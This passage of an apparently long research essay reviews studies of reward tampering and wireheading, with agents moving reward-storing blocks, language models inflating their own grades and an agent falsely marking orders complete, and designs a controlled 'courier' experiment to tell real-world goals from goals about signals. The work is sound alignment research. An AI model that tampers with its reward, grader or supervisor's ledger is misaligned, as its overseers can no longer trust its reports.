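The highest possible figures were roughly 55 and 15, so no model did well on either measure. The gap for the two GPT models is consistent with their using the bucket, but a model that doesn't know its task can hardly prefer false success at it. In a boat-racing task from the same set, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

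The Qwen model's matching tomato scores don't show that it deliberately avoided false evidence either. In another task, the thinking version earned a high safety score by walking onto a tile that could shut it down, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

The tomato agents could tamper only by standing on one square. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made tampering part of the physics of a simulated three-dimensional world. The simulator stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change the reward it receives by pushing or carrying them. Moving one block corrupts the received reward only until the simulator next writes a reward, but moving the other corrupts every later reward as well.

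In one task, small apples were worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Three kinds of agent used the blocks differently:

- An agent that learned from ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Moving the blocks changed its reading far more than collecting apples did.
- An agent that learned by copying a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. Here the blocks recorded what the demonstrator would have done.
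- An agent that learned from advice about the long-term value of each action mostly collected apples, but picked up a block when it came close enough to change the reading immediately.

The second agent's restraint comes from how it learned and doesn't show that it had a goal about apples. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, since an agent may knock a block over while exploring at random. They recommend comparing the agent with a baseline agent on both the amount of corruption and success at the task.

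Training can also remove the reward for tampering without teaching the agent to value the task for its own sake. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent picked two actions independently at each step. It carried out one and asked a supervisor to rate the other, and the algorithm learned only from that rating.

Suppose carrying a block adds 10 to every rating. Ordinary training credits those 10 points to carrying the block. Under the new method, they go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. Let k be that action, δ(k) its honest rating, c the inflation, and π(k) the probability that the agent picks k. On average, training changes the agent by

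E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)]

The inflation drops out because it doesn't depend on k, and the average of ∇ log π(k) is zero. The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally. In the REALab experiments, agents trained by standard methods tampered. Agents trained this way did not, and they still did well at the task. Such an agent could have a goal about its ratings and still leave the blocks alone, because it had no reason during training to connect the two.

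### Models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives language models a simpler way to control their reward. The study trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the reward was an external score. In a second, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score. In a third, the model's grade was its reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between their results should come from the reward.

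On summaries, self-grades that counted as rewards exceeded the external scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Self-grades that didn't count exceeded them by about 0.55, so only around 0.37 of the inflation came from the link to reward. Llama's self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. Its external score was 0.20 when that score was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

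The researchers prove that an agent maximising its reward will manipulate the measurement if doing so always pays 1 and honest work pays less. Their bound on the advantage is

Q(manipulate) − Q(work) ≥ 1 − r

where Q is the total expected reward from each choice and r is the most that honest work can pay in one step. This explains the high grades, but not the poor summaries. The model wrote an answer and then a grade, so it could have earned the maximum by giving full marks to a good summary. Training had simply stopped rewarding it for writing one. The model never had to choose between good work and a high grade, as the courier must choose between the crate and the photograph.

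A grade of 1 also doesn't establish that the model believed its summary was good. The grade is text that the model wrote, so an experimenter would have to measure its belief separately.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

An agent can also fail to do its task without preferring the false signal. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs, which it can relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. If D is the sum of the squares of the needs, the extra reward at each step is the reduction in D. Each need starts at 0.5, and the rewards over an episode add up to

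D_start − D_end ≤ 3 × 0.5² = 0.75

The researcher then added an action that sets every need to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second puzzle, they learned the task in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20, when an automatic search had designed the extra reward.

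Giving up the task was a poor way for these agents to collect reward, even though they seemed to prefer relief to the task. Resetting the needs once or twice and then solving the first puzzle would have earned at least 1.46, after a small discount for delay, in every layout the researcher checked. The agents earned about 0.7. Their choices were close to random, and in the runs where needs grew slowly, they used the reset action on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. The researcher concludes that the agents had failed to learn the task, and that the reward did not favour abandoning it.

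Agents solved the first puzzle in 3 of 20 runs when each reset carried a penalty of 0.01, and in all 20 when the penalty was 0.1. A courier that wanted only the picture would also switch to fetching the crate if the penalty for taking photographs were large enough. But the researcher applied the reset penalties during training, so they affected what the agents learned. To measure a preference, an experimenter should train the courier first, then tell it the new penalties and see what it chooses.

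### Habits and unknown options

A courier rewarded in training for hanging photographs may keep hanging them out of habit. The experimenter can test this by offering a photograph when the crate is already in G and the camera shows it there. Hanging it is then worth −0.02 under either goal, so a courier that still does so is probably acting from habit. A courier that doesn't hang it may have a goal about the picture, or may have learned the habit only for empty rooms. The experimenter could then tell this courier that the camera will stay off until the job ends. If it wants a picture of the crate, it should not hang the photograph.

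The opposite problem arises when a courier doesn't tamper because it never discovered that it could. Kumar and colleagues point out that agents are more likely to tamper by accident when the feedback mechanism is close to the objects they need for the task. If the camera hangs in a locked cupboard that the courier has never opened, its failure to tamper is no evidence about its goal.

Avoiding one of these problems can cause the other. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an agent that can either carry dirt to a bin or, more easily, hide it from a sensor. An agent trained on the sensor's score will have practised hiding dirt for reward. If the experimenter rewards only real disposal and makes hiding impossible during training, the agent may not know how hiding works when it later gets the chance.

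One solution is to teach the agent about tampering without rewarding it for tampering during its own task. The courier could watch someone hang a photograph and then predict what the camera will show. The experimenter could also give it a different job, such as fooling thieves who are watching the feed, to check that it can use a photograph when it has a reason to. If it then leaves the camera alone in its ordinary job, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

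### A false record and a false belief

Tampering with a record doesn't necessarily change what the agent believes. Suppose the courier's supervisor keeps a ledger of where the crate is, and the courier can alter it. After changing the entry to "in G", the courier still knows that the crate is in H. If its goal is for the entry to be "in G", that goal is about something in the world, because the entry stays the same whatever the courier believes.

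The same point applies when a language-model agent games an external grader. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), for example, an agent can raise its score by marking orders complete without reconciling them with the delivery records.

Offering several forms of tampering would help distinguish these goals. Suppose the job ends after one choice, each form of tampering carries a penalty of 0.02, and fetching the crate still carries a penalty of 0.1. Fetching corrects the picture, the courier's memory and the ledger, while each act of tampering changes only one of them. Rewriting the memory also erases any trace of the rewriting.

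| What the courier wants | Fetch the crate | Hang a photograph | Rewrite its own memory | Alter the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crate to be in G | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| The camera to show it in G | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| To believe that it is in G | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| The ledger to say that it is in G | 0.90 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

An experimenter who offered only the ledger would see the first three couriers fetch the crate and could not tell them apart.

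For many language-model agents, one file serves as both the supervisor's record and the agent's memory. If such an agent writes "crate in G" in the file, it may be trying to mislead the supervisor or to change what it will believe when it next reads the file. To distinguish these motives, the experimenter can keep two copies, one for the supervisor and one that the agent reads at the start of its next session, and tell the agent which is which. If the agent also sees a score calculated from the supervisor's copy, its goal might be to see a high score. The experimenter should therefore hide the score in some runs, tell the agent beforehand, and check whether it still alters the supervisor's copy.

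## Other explanations of the results, and a design that controls for them

Suppose an experimenter edits the courier's belief, lets it discover the mistake and offers it a photograph to hang in front of the camera. If the courier fetches the crate instead, it may want the crate to be in room G. But it may just have a habit of fetching crates, or the edit may have had an effect that the experimenter didn't intend. Each of these other explanations needs its own control, and the experimenter has to build in most of the controls before the first test.

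### Edits that miss, distort or damage

An edit can change one copy of a belief and leave another in place, as Mini and colleagues suspected of their edits to the maze network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* why this may be common in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total that later layers read. Several layers may read and update a belief stored in this total, so an experimenter may have to edit several layers to change what the network does.

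Suppose the courier uses one copy of "the crate is in G" to choose a destination and another to steer, and the experimenter changes only the first copy to H. The courier sets off for H, then slows down and turns back to G because the two copies conflict. A courier that cared about the crate might behave the same way, because it doubted its belief and went to check on the crate. To detect an incomplete edit, the experimenter can let unedited couriers watch somebody take the crate to H. If 98% of them drive to H but only 60% of the edited couriers do, the edit probably left part of the belief unchanged.

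An edit can also change a representation that the network never uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activity has two parts, one containing an accurate map of the world and the other supplying everything that later layers read. A probe would find the map and register any edit to it, but the edit wouldn't change the network's behaviour. An experimenter who trusted the probe might conclude that the courier ignores its own beliefs. The probe that guided an edit therefore can't be the only check on it. The courier's predictions, such as what it expects the camera in H to show, are a better check.

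Even an edit that reaches the whole belief may put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens when researchers copy part of the activity from one run into another. Suppose two numbers describe the activity, and in normal runs of a certain kind they always fall inside a circle of radius r. One run gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the circle. An experimenter who takes the first number from one run and the second from the other gets (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

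√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

This is well outside the circle, although both numbers came from normal runs. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape, some combinations like this will fall outside it. They also tested three common editing methods, and with each one the edited activity differed from normal activity by more than samples of normal activity differ from one another.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activity h by a table of weights W, a change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Others activate pathways that normal runs never use. The courier might then drive to H for a reason unrelated to the crate, and the experimenter would mistake this for a successful belief edit. Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, which affect behaviour only in other situations. A courier with a dormant change could drive to H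 as expected but then make a strange choice when offered the photograph, and the experimenter would attribute that choice to its goal.

The experimenter can reduce this risk by copying activity from a run that differs only in where the crate is, and by rejecting any edit that takes the network further from its normal states than those states are from one another. Grant and colleagues trained an editing method to keep the activity close to normal. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced departures from normal activity without making the edits less accurate, though they describe it as a first step.

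Edits made through further training can change what an agent is willing to do as well as what it believes. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven language models to report when researchers had altered their activations, and mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities. Even so, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%, with its activations unaltered. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

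Similarly, documents that teach the courier that the crate is in H might make it care less about crates. If it then leaves the crate there, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it never wanted the crate in G. The couriers that watched the move are again a useful comparison, because they have the same belief without the edit. If they will accept a penalty of 0.5 to bring the crate back and the edited couriers will accept only 0.2, the edit has changed something besides the belief.

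The edited courier might also look indifferent because it can no longer open doors, even though it still wants the crate back. The experimenter can check this by giving it another job from its training that needs the same skills, such as taking a different crate from H to room K.

### Edits that fade or spread

An edit that works at first may stop working before disclosure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RolloutFaith*, using three world models on three tasks, including the video game CoinRun. World models are networks that predict what an environment will look like next, then base each further prediction on the last. At one step, the researchers replaced part of the network's activity with the activity it would have computed from the real observation, then let it continue predicting without further edits.

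In one CoinRun example, the edit raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, against 61.3% in an unedited run, so the benefit had shrunk from 24.2 percentage points to 8.7. On average, the edits helped over the next eight steps in all nine combinations of network and task, but the benefit was smaller than the immediate one in six combinations and larger in three. In a network called DIAMOND, on a task with a moving cart and pole, it grew from 6.0 points to 9.0.

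Yao and colleagues then restored one part of each network's state at a time to find what carried the effect forward. In DIAMOND it was mostly the newest predicted image, in DreamerV3 the memory that passes from step to step, and in STORM both the current state and the stored history. An experimenter who wants to give the courier a lasting false belief therefore has to find out which parts of its state carry information from one step to the next.

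These edits corrected mistakes, whereas a belief edit introduces one. The networks also received no new observations after the edits, so a courier with a working camera would probably lose a false belief sooner.

Suppose the edited courier drives towards H for ten steps and then turns back to G. It may be correcting an error, or its old belief may have returned without any new evidence. The experimenter can check for this by reading the belief at every step in edited couriers that never reach disclosure. Repeating the edit at each step would maintain the edited belief until disclosure, when the editing has to stop. The experimenter should also read the courier's beliefs about other crates, in case the edit has changed them too.

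The experimenter should test the edit on runs that weren't used to design it. Yao and colleagues tested ten methods that had to estimate the right correction without seeing the real observation, in 90 combinations of method, network and task. In 68 of them, the edits did worse on new runs than on the runs used to select them, and in 25, an edit that had helped on the selection runs was harmful on the new ones.

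### Whether the agent notices the interference

An agent that notices an edit may start checking its surroundings, and an experimenter could mistake this for concern about the crate. Language models sometimes notice such edits. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Some models could occasionally report the injection and name the concept. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a sham condition in that study produced no false reports in 100 trials.

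How often a model reports edits is a poor measure of how often it detects them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of injected edits. When the researchers removed the part of its activity that produces refusals, it reported 63.8%, while its false-report rate rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers think training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports.

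In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) came closer to a single edit of the courier's memory. They altered a model's activations only while it processed the start of a conversation, then asked the model about the change. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%. This rose to 39.9%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, when the prompt included a document on how a model might have access to its earlier states. A readout of the intermediate layers showed a much stronger "yes" that faded in the last few layers. The same document made a larger Llama model less accurate, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

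Other experiments also found that models can register interference without reporting it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers changed a model's answer while the model was writing it. The change raised measured surprise in all 19 models, but almost none said that anyone had tampered with the text. Those that commented blamed a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed models' behaviour and remained readable in their activations, but they reported it hardly more often than in matched control conditions.

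A "yes" answer can also be misleading. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that in 29% of trials at one setting, a model with altered activations also claimed to feel that it had hands. The model claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so they still think the detection is real. But it seems to detect only that something is odd. When it named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" three times out of four. A courier might likewise become generally wary after an edit without any specific doubt about the crate.

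An edited agent can appear to correct itself to pursue its task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant subjects while it answered questions. In 3.8% of its answers, the model stopped, restarted and did better, although the steering continued. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. But an unsteered model given an answer that had already gone off topic restarted more often than the steered model did, so the restarts were largely a reaction to the text. The text only partly explained how well the steered model then kept to the topic. With stronger steering, the answers degenerated into repetition, so a lack of correction there may only reflect damage to the model.

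The usual control is a sham edit, which changes the activations by the same amount without changing the belief under study. Random noise is a poor sham because models may not detect it. One of Rivera and Africa's trained models correctly reported no injected concept in 94% of trials with random changes of equal size. If the courier checks the camera after a real edit but not after noise, the reason may be that it detected only the real edit. A better sham changes a meaningful but irrelevant belief, such as which charger is free. The experimenter can also copy in activations from another run where the crate was in the same room, as Mini and colleagues did in their comparison of mazes.

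The experimenter can't assume that an agent failed to notice an edit just because it obeyed it. When Rivera and Africa used edits to push models towards wrong answers, the models trained to detect edits gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did.

### Habits and misnamed variables

A courier that fetches the crate after finding room G empty may be running a routine in which seeing bare floor triggers a trip to the nearest store room. Mini and colleagues found signs of something similar in the maze agent. Three measures of distance correctly predicted in 82.4% of mazes whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps to it. If the agent planned its route, its success should depend mainly on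 the number of steps, so seeing the cheese nearby probably triggered the approach.

To test whether the courier is following a routine, the experimenter can block its usual route or put the crate somewhere the routine would never lead. The experimenter can also tell the courier that the crate is bolted to the floor of G, since guarding a bolted crate achieves nothing.

The experimenter may also have misidentified the feature of the world that the goal refers to. The earlier courier seemed satisfied by false evidence because its goal was about the yellow label. A probe trained only on runs where the label was on the crate could lead to the same mistake, because it might track the label's position instead of the crate's. The experimenter should separate the crate from its label, its weight and its usual position, both when training probes and when testing the courier.

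As a further check, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose training an equally simple probe on the network's raw input. If this probe can read the crate's position from the picture, then finding the position inside the network shows little about what the network has learned.

### Training couriers that understand tampering

All of these controls fit into one experiment, run in a simulated building where the experimenter always knows the crate's real position and can make exact copies of each courier. The couriers have a memory that lasts from step to step and can predict the results of their actions. Their reward depends on how long the crate is really in G. The crate's label, weight and position within the room vary at random, and the couriers also learn to deliver other crates to other rooms.

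One group trains with a camera that is always accurate, and the other with a camera that sometimes freezes, though the reward still depends on the real crate. If training with a faulty camera encourages goals about the crate, as suggested earlier, more couriers in the second group than in the first should choose the crate over false evidence.

Both groups have separate lessons on tampering. The courier watches someone hang a photograph, rewrite a memory or reset a counter, and earns reward for predicting what the camera will show, what the courier will remember and where the crate will be. During the crate job, the courier can reach all the tampering tools. If it uses one, the trainers stop the run and exclude it from training, and they score the remaining runs only against one another. The courier can therefore tamper and understands tampering, but training neither rewards nor discourages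 it directly. If the trainers kept those runs, the courier would learn that tampering isn't rewarded, and the later tests would measure that lesson.

Before testing trained couriers, the experimenter should run every test on planners with known goals. For example, one planner would score its plans by the crate's predicted position and another by the predicted picture. If the tests can't identify goals that the experimenter wrote, they won't identify goals learned in training.

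### The sequence of tests

1. The experimenter copies each trained courier and uses a fresh copy for every test, so that no test affects another.
2. While the camera is off and the courier is charging, someone moves either the crate or a decoy crate. The experimenter then gives the courier either a real edit ("the crate is in H") or a sham edit of the same size ("charger 2 is free"). This produces all four combinations of world and belief. In a further condition, unedited copies watch someone take the crate to H.
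3. To check the belief, the experimenter reads it at every step and compares it with the courier's camera predictions and with where it heads from different starting points.
4. To check the goal, the experimenter compares edited copies with copies that watched the move. They should accept the same penalty to fetch the crate and make the same choices in the later tests.
5. To check its abilities, the experimenter has the courier deliver a different crate and predict the result of each form of tampering.
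6. At disclosure, the courier sees inside the room. The experimenter reads its belief again, since agents sometimes fail to update.
7. The experimenter offers the courier a look into G at various prices, and in other runs a chance to pay to keep the door shut.
8. Copies that know the crate is in H choose between fetching it and one form of tampering at a time.

The experimenter should set the pass marks for these checks in advance and, before seeing what the couriers choose, exclude any that fail. Otherwise, the experimenter would be tempted to find something wrong with couriers that made unwelcome choices.

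### What each goal predicts

The table uses the same invented numbers as before. Success is worth 1, fetching subtracts 0.1 and each act of tampering subtracts 0.02. In the two tests about looking into G, the courier is 95% confident that the crate is there. The counter is an internal signal that gains a point at each step where the courier is at least 90% confident that the crate is in G. The habit is to visit, look and fetch as in training, whatever the result.

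| Test | Wants the crate in G | Wants the picture to show it | Wants high confidence | Wants confidence of at least 0.9 | Wants a high counter | Fixed habit | Same for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate secretly moved to H, before disclosure | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | **Yes** |
| Belief edited to H, camera off | Drives to H | Drives to H | Drives to H | Drives to H | Drives to H | Drives to H | **Yes** |
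| Learns that the crate is in H, can only fetch or wait | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | **Yes** |
| Learns that the crate is bolted down in G | Stops guarding | Stops guarding | Stops guarding | Stops guarding | Stops guarding | Keeps guarding | No |
| Can look for 0.01 and repair a loss | Looks | Looks | Looks | Declines | Declines | Looks | No |
| Can pay 0.03 to keep the door shut, no repair possible | Declines | Declines | Declines | Pays | Pays | Declines | No |
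| Fetch, or hang a photograph | Fetches | Hangs it | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | No |
| Fetch, or rewrite own memory | Fetches | Fetches | Rewrites | Rewrites | Rewrites | Fetches | No |
| Fetch, or set the counter to its maximum | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | Fetches | Sets it | Fetches | No |
| Real success it never notices, or false success it believes | Real | False | False | False | False | No prediction | No |

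In the last test, the false success includes a false picture and a false memory, and the courier stays parked for the rest of its shift whichever option it chooses.

The rows marked "Yes" are still worth running, even though they can't distinguish between the goals. A courier that behaves differently in those rows probably either didn't acquire the intended belief or has some goal or habit that the table leaves out.

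Only the memory test and the last test distinguish a courier that wants the crate in G from one that wants high confidence. Without them, an experimenter could test thousands of couriers and still be unable to tell these two goals apart, for the reason given in the earlier proof. The bolted crate distinguishes the habit from every goal but doesn't show which goal a courier has.

### How many couriers to train

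Suppose 80% of couriers trained with the faulty camera would choose the crate over a false memory, and 50% of those trained with the perfect camera would. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, a standard formula for the number in each group is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

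The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.5 and p̄ = 0.65, n is about 38.5, so the experimenter needs 39 couriers per group, or 78 in all. If four of the choice tests are equally important and the experimenter divides the 5% among them, each group needs about 55.

These have to be separately trained couriers, each with its own random starting point, because the question is what kind of goal the training tends to produce. Testing one courier 39 times would measure that courier's consistency. Suppose each of 39 couriers makes m = 100 choices, and choices by the same courier have a correlation ρ of 0.9. The 3,900 choices are then worth only

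39 · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ≈ 43

independent ones. Repeating a test helps to establish what each courier usually does, but it is no substitute for training more couriers. Yao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their data. They had 2,061 combinations of network, event and random seed, but these came from only 133 episodes and game levels, so they averaged the results within each episode or level before averaging across them.

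Copying a courier doesn't add another independent courier, but it lets each courier be tested in all four combinations of world and belief. The experimenter can then compare each courier with itself, so differences between couriers don't affect the comparison.

### If the experiment finds no difference

Suppose 25 of the 39 couriers in each group choose the crate. The faulty camera could still have had an effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points. If the true rates were 80% and 65%, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

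Equal rates also don't show that both groups have the same goals. A courier that wants the picture and one that wants the crate both refuse to rewrite their memories, so the experimenter has to compare the whole pattern of choices.

If the courier goes to the same place after real and sham edits, the real edit may have missed part of the belief or changed something the network doesn't use. In either case the manipulation failed, and the result isn't evidence about the courier's goal. If the tests also fail to distinguish the planners with known goals, the experimenter has to fix the tests before drawing any conclusion about trained couriers.

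The most informative null result would be that every check succeeds and no courier tampers. This would be good evidence that the representation-directed goals in the table don't explain most couriers' behaviour. With 39 couriers in a group, though, the true rate of tampering could still be as high as about 7% (one-sided 95% limit). Raising the penalty for fetching in some runs would help to detect couriers that give the picture only a little weight. The result would apply only to couriers with this design and training. A courier built on a language model would need its own experiment, because its training text would have covered cameras and forgery before its first delivery.
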